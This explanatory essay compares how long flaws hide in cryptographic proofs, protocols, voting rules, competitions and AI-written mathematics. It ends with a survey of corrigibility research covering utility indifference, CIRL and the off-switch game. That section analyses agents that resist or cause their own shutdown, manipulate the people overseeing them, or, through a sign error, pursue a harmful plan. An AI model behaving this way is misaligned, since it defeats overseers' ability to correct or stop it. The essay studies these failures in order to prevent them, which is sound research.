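Dilithium, the basis of NIST's signature standard ML-DSA, had a gap in its security proof. To sign a message m, the signer picks a random value w and computes a challenge c = H(w, m), where H is a hash function. The signer then computes a response from c and the secret key. Some responses would leak information about the key, so the signer discards them and tries again with a new w.

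The proof must show that seeing signatures does not help an attacker forge new ones. It treats H as a random function and replaces the real signer, in stages, with a simulator that has no secret key. The simulator picks the challenge first and then sets H(w, m) to that value. Earlier proofs did this only for the successful attempt, which slightly changed H's behavior.

Suppose half of all signing attempts fail. With a real signer, H gives a successful challenge for half of the values w that the signer tries. In the simulation, H gives a successful challenge for every w from a successful attempt. For a w from a failed attempt, H(w, m) is still undecided, so a later query gets a fresh random challenge, which is successful half the time. In total, 75% of the values get a successful challenge instead of 50%. An attacker could notice this only by guessing a discarded w. That is very unlikely,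 but the proof needed to show how unlikely, and the earlier versions did not.

Barbosa, Barthe and colleagues found the gap while formalizing a version of the proof in EasyCrypt, as they explain in *Fixing and Mechanizing the Security Proof of Fiat-Shamir with Aborts and Dilithium*. Lee (2023), a member of the team, announced it on a public mailing list on 5 March 2023. The gap was then 11 years old if counted from a 2012 proof of the general method, or five if counted from a 2018 proof that covered quantum attackers.

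The error was in the 2018 proof and did not lead to a break. The repaired proof gives a weaker guarantee than the original, but Dilithium's parameters have enough margin to reach the promised security levels.

Barbosa and colleagues argue that formal verification would have found the gap earlier if anyone had tried it on the affected proofs. That is plausible, but a separate team reported the same gap at the same time without a machine-checked proof. Careful work by hand could therefore find it too, although that took 11 years.

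The new EasyCrypt proof is about 6,000 lines long and covers only attackers with ordinary computers, because EasyCrypt could not yet handle the quantum version. This is a considerable limitation for a scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The team proved the quantum case on paper.

In 2020 Mikhail Kudinov, Evgeniy Kiktenko and Aleksey Fedorov pointed out a four-year-old error in the security argument for SPHINCS+, another signature scheme that NIST selected. The error went back to a 2016 proof. Andreas Hülsing and Kudinov published a repaired proof in 2022 without changing the scheme, and researchers later verified a proof in EasyCrypt, a proof assistant. The repair did not carry over directly to a related scheme, XMSS, because an attacker there has more control over the data being signed. XMSS needed a new proof, which researchers also checked in EasyCrypt. The computer checks gave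 more assurance that the repairs were correct, but they came too late to help find the original error.

### The exact size at which the no-show paradox becomes unavoidable

Moulin's 1988 theorem about rules that follow Condorcet's principle needed 25 voters. In 2016 Felix Brandt, Christian Geist and Dominik Peters used a SAT solver to find the smallest number of voters at which the no-show paradox is unavoidable with four candidates.

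They could describe the problem with one variable for each possible set of ballots and each candidate. The variable is true if the rule elects that candidate with those ballots. The solver then has to satisfy three conditions:

- Exactly one candidate wins for each set of ballots.
- A candidate who beats every rival in two-way contests wins.
- Adding a voter's ballot never changes the winner to someone whom that voter likes less.

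Values that satisfy all three define a complete voting rule as a list of winners. The solver found such a rule for elections with up to 11 voters. No such rule exists for 12 voters, and the researchers used the solver's output to write a proof of this that people can check by hand. Researchers have to simplify the problem before using this approach because, even ignoring the order of the ballots, 11 voters ranking four candidates can cast about 286 million different sets of ballots.

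The exact answer came 28 years after Moulin's theorem. It showed that small committees can avoid a trade-off that larger electorates cannot, but it did not reveal a new flaw in any rule, since the paradox was already known. A SAT solver suits this question because the three conditions define it completely. A network protocol, however, also depends on software and people's behavior, which a model may omit.

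### The Selfie attack on TLS 1.3

TLS 1.3 lets two computers authenticate each other with a secret key shared in advance instead of certificates. Drucker and Gueron's 2019 paper *Selfie* described an attack on this option. Suppose two computers, Alice and Bob, share such a key, and each can open connections as a client and accept them as a server.

1. Alice's client sends Bob a message to open a connection.
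2. An attacker intercepts the message and sends it back to Alice.
3. Alice's server has the right key, so it accepts the message and replies.
4. The attacker returns this reply to Alice's client, which accepts it as coming from Bob.

Alice now believes she has a secure connection to Bob, but she is connected to herself. The attacker does not need the key. Drucker and Gueron demonstrated the attack on OpenSSL, a widely used TLS program.

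The attack became public about eight months after the IETF published TLS 1.3 and five years after drafting began. Similar attacks were already known, including one on SPEKE, another key-exchange protocol, that researchers reported in 2014.

Several teams had published proofs about TLS 1.3 by then. *Selfie's Reflections on Formal Verification for TLS 1.3* (nadim.computer, 2019), written by a co-author of one of these studies, explains what went wrong. That team built two kinds of model. In the ProVerif models, authentication counted as correct if the key belonged to the two parties, even if Alice's client had authenticated Alice herself. In the CryptoVerif models, only one client and one server had each key. This restriction prevented the attack, but the standard did not require it. The analysts had accidentally made their model safer than the protocol, as Burrows and colleagues did in 1989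 when their translation of message 2 named Bob.

The co-author argued in the nadim.computer post that the attack matters little in practice, because a client that receives its own messages will usually treat them as corrupt and close the connection. That is reasonable for web browsing, where a browser does not also act as a server. But Drucker and Gueron point out that the option suits networks in which every computer acts as both client and server. If two file servers store backups for each other, for example, one could save its backup to its own disk instead of the other's without detecting the error.

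The post also defended the earlier proofs. They addressed more damaging attacks, such as those that had exposed whole sessions in older versions of TLS, and none was presented as ruling out Selfie. The co-author suggested that formal verification might be why attacks on TLS 1.3 had been limited to unusual situations. This may be true, but many teams studied the protocol in many ways, so it is hard to tell how much verification contributed.

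According to *Searching for Selfie in TLS 1.3 with the Cryptographic Protocol Shapes Analyzer* (2021), Drucker and Gueron discovered the Selfie attack by identifying a gap in the proofs. As with OCB2, the proofs were inadequate but still useful, because they were exact enough to give later readers something specific to check.

### The 2020 model of WPA2

In 2020, Cremers and colleagues published the first formal model of WPA2 detailed enough to show the key reinstallation attack. By then WPA2's handshake was 16 years old, and the attack had been public for three years.

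Tamarin users had traditionally assumed perfect encryption, so an attacker without the key learned nothing from encrypted messages. Repeating a counter value does no harm in such a model, so a search could not find the attack. Cremers and colleagues changed the model so that an attacker could exploit repeated values. In their slides, they describe such repetition as revealing the key. Real attackers often learn less, but the simplification is safe because a proof against a stronger attacker also covers a weaker one.

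The team modeled seven parts of the standard, including a power-saving sleep mode that had seemed irrelevant to security. The team proved that, with certain repairs, the keys stayed secret and the handshake authenticated both sides.

The work took about 12 person-months, much of it spent understanding the standard, and the researchers had to supply many intermediate statements to help Tamarin. That is little effort compared with 13 years of exposure for most of the world's Wi-Fi users. However, Tamarin did not exist in 2004, and the researchers in 2020 already knew about the attack, so they knew they had to model the packet counter. Earlier analysts would have had to include it without that knowledge.

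### How AI has changed the cost of proofs

AI systems can now do much of the work of writing a machine-checked proof. Ma, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *ShannonProver*, divide this work into three phases. An expert first writes the specification, which defines the scheme, the attacker and the security goal. The main theorem then has to be broken into smaller statements, and each of these needs a proof that EasyCrypt accepts. Their system, ShannonProver, automates everything after the specification. They compared it with experts on two encryption schemes:

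| Scheme | Experts' time | ShannonProver's time |
|---|---|---|
| MEE-CBC | A few person-weeks | 2 hours |
| ChaCha20-Poly1305 | A few person-months | About 5 hours |

The experts' figure for ChaCha20-Poly1305 is an estimate based on similar projects, because no record of the actual effort survives. ShannonProver also started with specifications and theorems that people had already written, so its times do not include that work. Even so, it saves a lot of time. Ma and colleagues report that machine-checked proofs for ML-KEM, NIST's new encryption standard, took more than ten experts one or two years.

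The AI's mistakes do not make the resulting proof less reliable, because EasyCrypt rejects invalid steps. The researchers also prevented the AI from changing the definitions or the main theorem, since it could otherwise have proved something easier instead.

AI can also help people who have little experience with proof assistants. *Ax-Prover* (Breen, Del Tredici and colleagues, 2026) describes a cryptography researcher who worked with an AI system to check a recent result about the branch number of a matrix, which measures how well a step in a cipher spreads changes through the data. With the system, the researcher completed a Lean proof on a laptop within two days and found a subtle gap in the original informal argument. If work like this becomes routine, researchers could check many proofs before publishing them instead of years later.

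### Whether the formal statement matches the intention

As proofs become easier to produce, more of the remaining difficulty lies in deciding what to prove. A proof assistant rejects an invalid step, but it accepts a valid proof of a theorem about the wrong protocol. Selfie and WPA2 both exposed this weakness before AI could write such proofs.

AI systems can also write formal statements, but they make mistakes. Breen and colleagues discuss Lean Workbook, a collection of 57,000 mathematical problems that AI translated into Lean. Its reported accuracy after filtering was 93.5%, which would leave about 3,700 wrong statements. Later studies found errors in meaning in a significant share of the examples. A protocol standard with thousands of pages would probably be harder to translate than these problems.

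Checking the statement is therefore probably the harder part for a team with a system like ShannonProver. The evidence is indirect, because nobody has compared the time and error rates for the two tasks on the same set of protocols.

Researchers can make mismatches easier to find in several ways. For TLS 1.3, Cremers and colleagues published an annotated copy of the specification that showed which parts they had modeled, how, and what they had simplified. The WPA2 team removed the repairs from its model to confirm that the known attacks reappeared. Testing the TLS models against known reflection attacks might have exposed Selfie, but such tests can't include attacks nobody has thought of.

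Another approach connects the proof to the software people run. *Completing the Chain* (Barbosa, Dupressoir and colleagues, 2026) verifies an implementation of XMSS and links it to a machine-checked security proof. This removes the gap between the formal specification and the program. But the researchers transcribed that specification from the published standard, so someone still has to check that it matches the standard and that the standard provides what its users need.

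### Earlier discovery or shorter latency

Formal verification found flaws earlier in selected projects, but the evidence doesn't show that it shortens the time flaws stay hidden in formal mechanisms generally. Verification removed flaws from TLS 1.3 and Logres before anyone relied on either. For SPHINCS+ and WPA2, people found the problems first and used computers mainly to check the repairs.

Selfie became public within a year of the release of TLS 1.3, whereas the WPA2 attack took 13 years. Verification explains at most part of this difference, because TLS 1.3 was also easier to analyze and received far more attention. The comparison also covers only one flaw in each protocol. The published cases are a biased sample, since researchers tend to choose important protocols to verify, and a project that finds a flaw makes a more interesting paper than one that stalls.

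Verification can raise the average latency of the flaws that enter use. Suppose 100 flaws would enter use without any checking. Half are easy to find and stay hidden for an average of 2 years, while the other half are hard to find and stay hidden for an average of 50. If verification before release catches 80% of the easy flaws and 20% of the hard ones, 10 easy and 40 hard flaws remain, and the average rises from 26 years to about 40.

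| | No verification | Verification before release |
|---|---|---|
| Easy flaws that enter use | 50 | 10 |
| Hard flaws that enter use | 50 | 40 |
| Average latency | 26 years | 40 years |
| Total time that flaws stay hidden in use | 2,600 years | 2,020 years |

Verification halves the number of flaws in use and reduces the total time they stay hidden. But the average time per flaw rises by more than half, because most of the remaining flaws are hard to find. A study that recorded only the ages of flaws discovered after release would make verification look harmful.

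## What adversarial review finds early and what it misses

In adversarial review, people or AI systems try to break a mechanism in any way they can, whereas formal verification checks it against properties that someone has written down. Reviewers have exposed flaws in some designs within days, but other designs have survived years of attack and failed soon afterwards.

### How it differs from peer review

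Academic reviewers have little incentive to check long proofs. Organized adversarial review gives people a clear target and a reason to attack it. The designers commit to a fixed version, and the organizers define in advance what counts as a break, such as any attack that takes less computation than breaking AES-128. Whoever finds a break gets a publication or a cash reward.

The definition of a break is useful only if people can tell whether an attack meets it. *Crypto horror stories*, by Bernstein and Lange, describes a 2019 paper that solved a lattice problem "more than a million times faster" than before. Estimates of lattice security were so imprecise that nobody was sure whether the speedup damaged the lattice designs still in the post-quantum competition.

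### How a cryptographic competition runs

The largest organized reviews of this kind are competitions to choose new ciphers and other cryptographic designs. Bernstein (2024), in *Cryptographic competitions*, describes several of them, including CAESAR, which he organized to find better authenticated encryption schemes. A competition usually has four stages:

1. The organizers publish a call for submissions, 5 to 30 months before the deadline in the competitions Bernstein lists.
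2. Designers submit a specification and supporting documents. CAESAR also required software, an explanation of how someone could have hidden a weakness in the design, and a statement that the designers had not done so.
3. The organizers publish the submissions, and anyone may attack them.
4. A committee shortens the list over several rounds and selects one or more winners. CAESAR's committee had to base its decisions on published analyses, and designers had to answer criticism in public.

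| Competition | Initial designs | Designs in the last round | Selected | Months from submission to selection | Months in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES | 15 | 5 | 1 | 28 | 14 |
| eSTREAM | 34 | 16 | 8 | 36 | 12 |
| SHA-3 | 51 | 5 | 1 | 48 | 22 |
| CAESAR | 56 | 7 | 6 | 59 | 11 |
| Post-quantum, first selection | 69 | 15 | 4 | 55 | 24 |

The last round of a cipher competition matters most for security, because attackers can then concentrate on a few designs. For AES, NIST accepted comments on the five finalists for only nine months. A group of European experts called the effort spent evaluating the finalists' security "very limited" compared with the 17 person-years IBM had put into DES, an earlier standard.

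By January 2024, almost five years after the CAESAR competition ended, nobody had publicly reported a serious problem with any of its six winners.

### The first ten days of the post-quantum competition

NIST posted the 69 post-quantum submissions on 21 December 2017. Bernstein and Lange recorded how many of them researchers had attacked by the end of each year:

| Date | Designs attacked so far | New since the previous date |
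|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2017 | 8 | 8 in ten days |
| 31 December 2018 | 22 | 14 in a year |
| 31 December 2019 | 30 | 8 in a year |

At the pace of the first ten days, researchers would have attacked all 69 designs within three months. The counts of attacked designs include some that were only less secure than claimed, so they cannot be compared directly with the stricter count of 33 breaks by November 2023.

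The early attacks show that many experts were ready to start work as soon as the designs appeared, but not how well the competition exposed difficult flaws. Reviewers find easy flaws first, and SIKE survived almost five years of the same competition before two teams broke it.

### How competitions can raise risk

Bernstein argues that competitions can create risks of their own. He doesn't call them a bad idea, though, and he knows of many more failures among designs selected without them.

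Few experts have the skill and the time to attack cryptographic designs. A competition attracts some of them, but it also creates work by encouraging people to submit new designs. The 69 post-quantum submissions came from 260 people. Bernstein therefore thinks it is "far from clear" that a design gets more analysis each year inside a competition than outside one.

When competition organizers direct attention to the most promising designs, the others get less. In its second round, the stream cipher competition eSTREAM chose 10 of its 27 designs as the focus for further analysis. F-FCSR was not among the ten, but it became one of the eight winners. Researchers then broke it using only 13 megabytes of its output, and eSTREAM removed it from its list of winners five months after the selection.

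Another problem is that competitions often reward speed. Bernstein illustrates the effect with a simple model. Let p(M) be the probability that someone publicly breaks a design within M months, and let p(∞) be the probability that anyone ever does. If the organizers wait 36 months and choose at random among the unbroken designs, the probability that the winner is breakable is

(p(∞) − p(36)) / (1 − p(36)).

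He imagines 1,000 designs, of which researchers break 100 within 36 months and another 10 over the following 12 years. A winner chosen at random from the 900 designs unbroken at 36 months then has at least a 1.1% chance of being breakable. If the organizers instead choose the fastest unbroken design, the risk depends on the failure rate among fast designs. The split below between fast and slow designs is hypothetical and shows how this could change the result.

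| | Fast designs | Slow designs | All designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Broken within 36 months | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Broken later | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Chance that a surviving design is breakable | 2.1% | 0.2% | 1.1% |

With these numbers, choosing the fastest survivor almost doubles the risk. Bernstein acknowledges that real data might show the opposite. A fast cipher also leaves users time for extra rounds of scrambling, which make attacks harder. But designers have learned that a large safety margin can make them lose the competition.

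AES is his main example. By his estimate, the finalist Serpent needed 12 rounds to resist known attacks at the required level and Rijndael needed 8. Serpent's designers proposed 32 rounds and Rijndael's proposed 10. The two full ciphers used about the same number of basic bit operations, so Serpent offered a much larger security margin for a similar amount of computation. But Rijndael ran faster in software because it looked up values in tables, and NIST chose it.

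The time those lookups take can reveal secret data. Rijndael's designers and NIST had claimed that the lookups were "not vulnerable to timing attacks", but Bernstein and others disproved this. Years of attacks on the cipher's mathematics had not settled whether it would leak secrets when run on a computer.

Academic cryptographers' need to publish creates a further risk, because both new designs and attacks on them make good papers. Bernstein writes that "the edge," where a cipher has only about as many rounds as it seems to need, "produces papers." Requiring every cipher to have twice that many rounds would prevent most breaks, but it would also make papers harder to write.

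Finally, the organizers may not want a secure winner. The US National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, held the competition that produced DES in the 1970s. According to an internal history that the National Security Agency (NSA) later had to release, the agency worked with both the Bureau and IBM, which designed DES. The NSA wanted a cipher strong enough for most purposes but weak enough for the agency to break. It asked IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56. Outsiders could see that the key was short but not that the NSA had helped choose its length.

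These examples show how competitions can fail, but not how often. Measuring that would require failure rates for similar designs chosen in other ways, and Bernstein says researchers have not systematically studied those rates.

### A Gemini review of a cryptography preprint

AI systems can now do some of this reviewing. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (Woodruff, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, 2026) describes how an internal version of Google's Gemini model found a fatal gap in a paper on succinct proofs.

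A succinct non-interactive argument, or SNARG, is a short proof that a claim is true, sent in a single message. Checking it takes far less time than checking the claim directly, so blockchains use such proofs to verify thousands of transactions at once. In December 2025 Ziyi Guan and Eylon Yogev claimed in a preprint to have constructed SNARGs for all of NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Their security proof relied only on the difficulty of learning with errors (LWE), a well-studied lattice problem. Woodruff and colleagues call such a construction a "holy grail" of the field.

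In the proposed scheme, the prover writes a long proof that a verifier can check by reading it in only a few places. The prover then sends a short commitment to that proof. The security argument uses a small digest of the proof. Guan and Yogev called this digest the proof's shadow, and computing it involves a random value.

The definition and the construction differed in what they required of shadows:

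- **Perfect consistency, in the definition:** If two valid proofs agree in the places the verifier reads, their shadows are identical for every random value.
- **Statistical consistency, in the construction:** The shadows of two such proofs are identical for most random values, but a few bad values can make them differ.

The difference matters because an attacker can choose among many proofs. Suppose each pair of matching proofs has different shadows for one random value in a million, and there are a trillion such pairs. Any given random value then produces different shadows for about a million pairs, and an attacker may need only one of them. The security proof relied on there being exactly one possible shadow once the commitment was opened. Without perfect consistency, that step fails, and a cheating prover might prove a false claim.

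### The review protocol and the response

Woodruff and colleagues found that simply asking a model to check a proof often produced a superficial review or invented errors. They told Gemini to work in five steps:

1. Write a review that only identifies errors and suggests improvements.
2. Criticize that review by checking every derivation and looking for invented or trivial objections.
3. Write a corrected review.
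4. Criticize the new review too, and make sure it covers the whole paper, including the appendices.
5. Write a final review.

The prompt allowed Gemini to call a proof complete only if it had verified every step. Otherwise it had to describe the proof as partial progress and mark each gap or unproven assumption.

The Google team sent the result to two outside cryptographers, Aayush Jain and Zhengzhong Jin, who confirmed that the gap was fatal to the main theorem but considered some of Gemini's other objections noise. Guan and Yogev agreed and added a note in red to their preprint. They also co-authored the Google paper, so its account of their response is presumably accurate.

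After the gap was found, Guan and Yogev revised *SNARGs for NP via Fiat–Shamir in the Plain Model* to compute the shadow without any randomness, which removes the bad values. But their result for all of NP now also requires indistinguishability obfuscation, a powerful and very inefficient way of hiding how a program works. Cryptographers already knew how to build SNARGs with it, so the revised result was no longer a breakthrough. The paper's eighth revision, dated 27 September 2026, has a different title, *Micali’s SNARG, Function Vector Commitments, and Fiat–Shamir* (Guan and Yogev, 2025).

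The gap resembles the one in OCB2, whose security proof also relied on a condition that the rest of the scheme did not meet. That error lasted 14 years, while this one became public within nine months. The difference may not be due to AI, because a claimed solution to a famous problem attracts careful readers, one of whom might soon have found the gap anyway. Woodruff and colleagues also present selected successes, so their paper does not show how often the same protocol misses a fatal error.

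### The release of 722 AI-written manuscripts

AI also increases the amount of work that needs review. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, with results on 372 problems. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026).

The next day OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction used in the other two. One withdrawn manuscript was dated 18 September, so its flaw had a latency of 19 days counting from that date but less than a day from publication.

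金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026) reports that OpenAI revised 14 other manuscripts to repair proofs, correct statements, clarify assumptions and update a citation. The withdrawals and revisions affected 17 of the 722 manuscripts, or 2.4%. This is not an estimate of the error rate, because some revisions were minor and nobody could have read all the manuscripts carefully in so short a time.

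About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's blog post *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The other 400 or so did not. OpenAI warned in the release notes that results without such code might contain errors, according to Chen's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (2026).

A proof assistant can confirm that a complete proof is valid, but human reviewers still have to check who first had the ideas in it. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes ten results that OpenAI published in August, each with a machine-checked proof. Within days, experts objected that the release used earlier ideas without credit, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026).

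### False alarms and reviewers' time

AI has made proofs much cheaper to produce than to review by hand. OpenAI put the total computing cost of its ten August results at about $2,000, and Chen reports that each October result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. But OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026) that research-level proofs are hard to verify without expert review.

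If an expert needs 20 hours to check a manuscript, checking the 400 or so without proof code would take roughly 8,000 hours, or more than four years of full-time work. It could take much longer, because some fields have only a few people who can follow a new proof.

Those reviewers may also refuse to do the work. 金融界 reported that the day after the October release, an association of professional mathematicians complained that nobody had asked for this work and urged colleagues to stop cooperating with OpenAI. Mathematicians also get little reward for finding a sign error in one of 722 manuscripts, whereas a cryptographer who breaks a competition entry can publish the attack.

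AI reviewers could take over much of the first reading, but experts would still have to check their objections. Suppose an AI reviews 1,000 proofs, of which 20 have a fatal gap. It catches 16 of these and wrongly reports a fatal gap in 10% of the sound proofs.

| | Proofs | Reported as having a fatal gap |
|---|---|---|
| With a fatal gap | 20 | 16 |
| Sound | 980 | 98 |
| Total | 1,000 | 114 |

Although only 14% of the reports are correct, checking 114 specific objections is far less work than reading 1,000 papers, and it would uncover most of the fatal gaps. But authors who receive many false reports may stop reading them.

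Nobody yet knows the real rates for cryptographic proofs, so these invented ones can't be replaced. The Gemini case involved one paper, and Woodruff and colleagues did not count the objections that Jain and Jin dismissed. Google has used the same approach to give preliminary feedback to people submitting papers to STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science. If Google published how many objections in that feedback the authors accepted, others could estimate how often such reviews are right.

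### From finding a flaw to fixing it

A quick discovery only helps users if someone acts on it. The response has ranged from a day to decades:

| Flaw | What happened after people knew of it |
|---|---|
| Sign error in OpenAI's manuscripts | OpenAI withdrew three papers within a day of releasing them |
| Gap in the SNARG preprint | The authors posted a warning and later changed the main result |
| Break of F-FCSR | eSTREAM removed the cipher within five months of selecting it |
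| Collisions in MD5 | Attackers were still exploiting them at least six years later |
| Short key in DES | Defenders denied the danger, which delayed stronger ciphers for decades |

MD5 turns a file into a short digest that is supposed to identify it. A collision is a pair of different files with the same digest, which lets an attacker substitute one for the other. MD5 was published in 1992, and cryptographers soon had reason to suspect that collisions were possible, but nobody publicly demonstrated one until 2004. In 2012 researchers announced that the Flame malware had been exploiting MD5 collisions since at least 2010, using a method that was new to public researchers.

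The quick responses involved work that few people yet relied on, whereas MD5 and DES were built into products around the world. Withdrawing a preprint takes minutes, but replacing a cipher requires many organizations to change their systems. A review is therefore worth more before a design is adopted than after, even if it finds the same flaw. Officials can also resist a technically easy change, as Medicare did after the auction experts' letters.

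### Whether review shortens latency

No study has shown that people find flaws in formal mechanisms sooner through adversarial review than through the same amount of attention without it. The post-quantum competition comes closest to showing a benefit, since people attacked eight designs in ten days. But the competition also prompted many of those designs, and some may have been hasty work with obvious flaws. Nobody knows how long the same flaws would have stayed hidden in designs published separately.

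Research on scientific papers offers only a loose comparison. Science Chronicle (2025) describes a study of retracted COVID-19 papers, in which the median time to retraction was 29 days for preprints and 139 days for peer-reviewed articles. Readers could criticize preprints publicly as soon as they appeared, which may have exposed errors faster. However, preprint servers may also withdraw papers more easily than journals do, so the difference could reflect faster withdrawal rather than faster discovery of errors. The figures also exclude flawed papers that were never retracted.

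Testing AI reviewers on old flaws has a different weakness, because their training data may include later papers that describe those flaws. A model asked to find the error in the 2004 paper on OCB2, for example, might repeat a published answer. A fairer test would use unpublished proofs or proofs with new errors inserted by experts.

OpenAI's 722 manuscripts would suit an experiment with human reviewers. An organizer could take the papers that have no proof code, offer a reward for errors in a randomly chosen half, leave the other half to ordinary readers, and record when people report each error. Writing machine-checked proofs for all these papers afterwards would reveal many of the errors that both groups had missed, information that historical records of hidden flaws lack.

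## Flaws found in formal proposals for AI goals

AI researchers have proposed formal goals and training procedures meant to keep AI systems under human control. Three well-known proposals are utility indifference (2010), cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (2016) and debate (2018). Each had a serious flaw that researchers reported within five years, sooner than most of the protocol and voting-rule flaws described so far. They found two of the flaws by working through small examples on paper, and the third by having people try the procedure.

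### Utility indifference

An agent that maximizes a score usually scores less if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent this. Rewarding it for shutting down gives it a reason to get itself switched off if the reward is large enough. In 2010 Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed adjusting the reward so that the agent expects the same score whether or not it is switched off. Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes this as the first technical proposal for any part of the problem.

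Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, analyzed a version with three steps. The agent takes an action a, people either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent takes a second action. Let N be the agent's score for its normal task and S its score for shutting down properly. Its total is N if nobody presses the button and S + f(a) if somebody does. The compensating term is

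f(a) = E[N | not pressed, a] − E[S | pressed, a],

where E means the expected value. The first part of f pays the agent what it would have expected to earn if nobody had pressed the button. The second part cancels whatever it expects to earn from S. The expected total is then the same whether or not anyone presses the button, so the agent won't pay even a tiny cost to change the chance of a press.

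Suppose the agent is writing control software for construction machinery. It can add a feature that stops the machines when someone presses the button, or it can skip the feature and save a little time.

| | Add the feature | Skip it |
|---|---|---|
| N if nobody presses the button | 99 | 100 |
| S if somebody does | 0 | −1,000 |
| Compensating term f | 99 | 1,100 |
| Total if somebody presses the button | 99 | 100 |

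The agent skips the feature. If machines keep running after a shutdown, it loses 1,000 points on S, but the compensating term rises by 1,001, which covers that loss and adds the point the agent gains on N by saving time. Soares and colleagues proved that such an agent will never give up anything, however small, to keep its shutdown mechanism working or to build it into new systems.

They also found that the agent chooses its first action as if nobody will ever press the button, which can give it a reason to press the button itself. In their example, the agent scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches the coin, it expects 5. It can also build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the agent's expected score given an unpressed button, E[N | not pressed], rises to 10, and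 it builds the arm. An agent that couldn't reach its own button might commit to doing damage after any disappointing result, so that people would press the button for it.

### How long the flaw lasted and what replaced the formula

The 2010 version used a slightly different term, the best expected N minus the best expected S. Arbital credits Eliezer Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein with the argument against it. If the agent takes into account that it will recalculate the term later, it loses nothing by damaging its ability to shut down, because the term rises to compensate. If it doesn't, it will disagree with its own later choices. Yudkowsky, Fallenstein and Armstrong all co-wrote the 2015 paper. The flaw in the original proposal therefore lasted four to five years, and Armstrong, who had made the proposal, helped report this kind of failure. The 2015 formula had a latency of zero, since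 its failures appeared in the same paper.

Several repairs had problems of their own. In one that Arbital describes, the agent treats the chance of a button press as fixed at, say, 25%. If an asteroid is almost certain to hit the Earth, the agent can commit to pressing the button if and only if the asteroid hits. The agent then calculates as if the asteroid had only a 25% chance of hitting.

Jessica Taylor's causal indifference (2016) works better. The agent prepares for both possible instructions but ignores its own influence on which one it receives. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) found that this gives the agent a reason to avoid building systems that can't be shut down, but no reason to keep people properly informed. In their counterexample, the agent manipulates a person who would otherwise have asked it to shut down, leaving that person with an expected utility of −1/4,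 where 0 is neutral. Carey and Everitt also proposed an algorithm that avoids these failures. Applying it directly, they acknowledged, requires knowing the person's true utility function, and anyone who knew that could program the agent to maximize it instead.

In January 2026, Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* presented what it calls the first complete formal solution to corrigibility in this setting. An agent is corrigible if it cooperates with attempts to correct it. Soares and colleagues had asked for an agent that shuts down on request, neither prevents nor causes the request, builds only systems that also obey, and otherwise does its job. Nayebi first proved that no single reward function can meet all five requirements in every environment where the agent can replace its reward with a higher one and some catastrophes earn a positive reward.

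Nayebi's solution uses five scores, in order of priority: waiting for permission, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. The weights are far enough apart that the task can never outweigh the safety scores. Small errors in learning these scores or in planning cause only a proportionally small chance of failure. However, the agent adds the weighted scores into a single number, so the solution's exemption from the first theorem must come from what the scores measure or which actions the model allows. In the single-round version, the agent asks permission before acting, so its usefulness is limited by how quick and well informed the person answering is. Nayebi also proved that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary agent modified by an attacker will ever become unsafe.

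Some results support the view that researchers have overstated the difficulty. Armstrong and Laurent Orseau showed in 2016 that Q-learning, a standard training method, doesn't teach an agent to avoid interruptions. A Q-learner values each situation by the best action available next, so it learns as if nobody will interrupt it. But according to Arbital, their analysis excludes agents that can modify themselves. The requirement that utility indifference failed most clearly was to preserve the off switch through such changes, so the view is more convincing for simple agents than for agents that write their own successors.

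### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) gives an agent a reason to accept correction by making it uncertain about its goal. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines it as a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state of the world s, the human's action a_H, the robot's action a_R, and a parameter θ that describes what the human wants. The human knows θ, but the robot knows only how likely each value is and learns more by watching the human.

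In one example, a paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. The human makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.51, a human working alone would make two paperclips. A robot that took this choice at face value would make 90 more, bringing the total value to 46.92. If the human instead makes one of each, the robot can infer that the two are almost equally valuable and make 50 of each, bringing the total to 51. This gives the human a reason to teach the robot through the choice of items, and the robot a reason to learn from it.

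*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by the same four researchers, applied this idea to shutdown. Suppose a robot thinks its plan is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10 to a human, who knows which. Acting immediately and switching itself off both have an expected value of 0. Letting the human decide has an expected value of 5, because the human will stop the plan only if it is harmful. The paper showed that such a robot has an incentive not to disable its off switch, provided the human is not too irrational.

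### Carey's sign error

The robot in these games is uncertain about θ but certain of the formula containing it. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, asked what happens if the programmers get the formula wrong. In Carey's example, θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A safe plan is worth 1 to the human and a risky plan is worth 2 − 52θ. There is a 10% chance that the programmers have made a sign error and the robot uses 2 + 52θ instead.

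| Plan | True value | Value to the faulty robot |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 1 |
| Risky, θ = 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Risky, θ = 1 | −50 | 54 |

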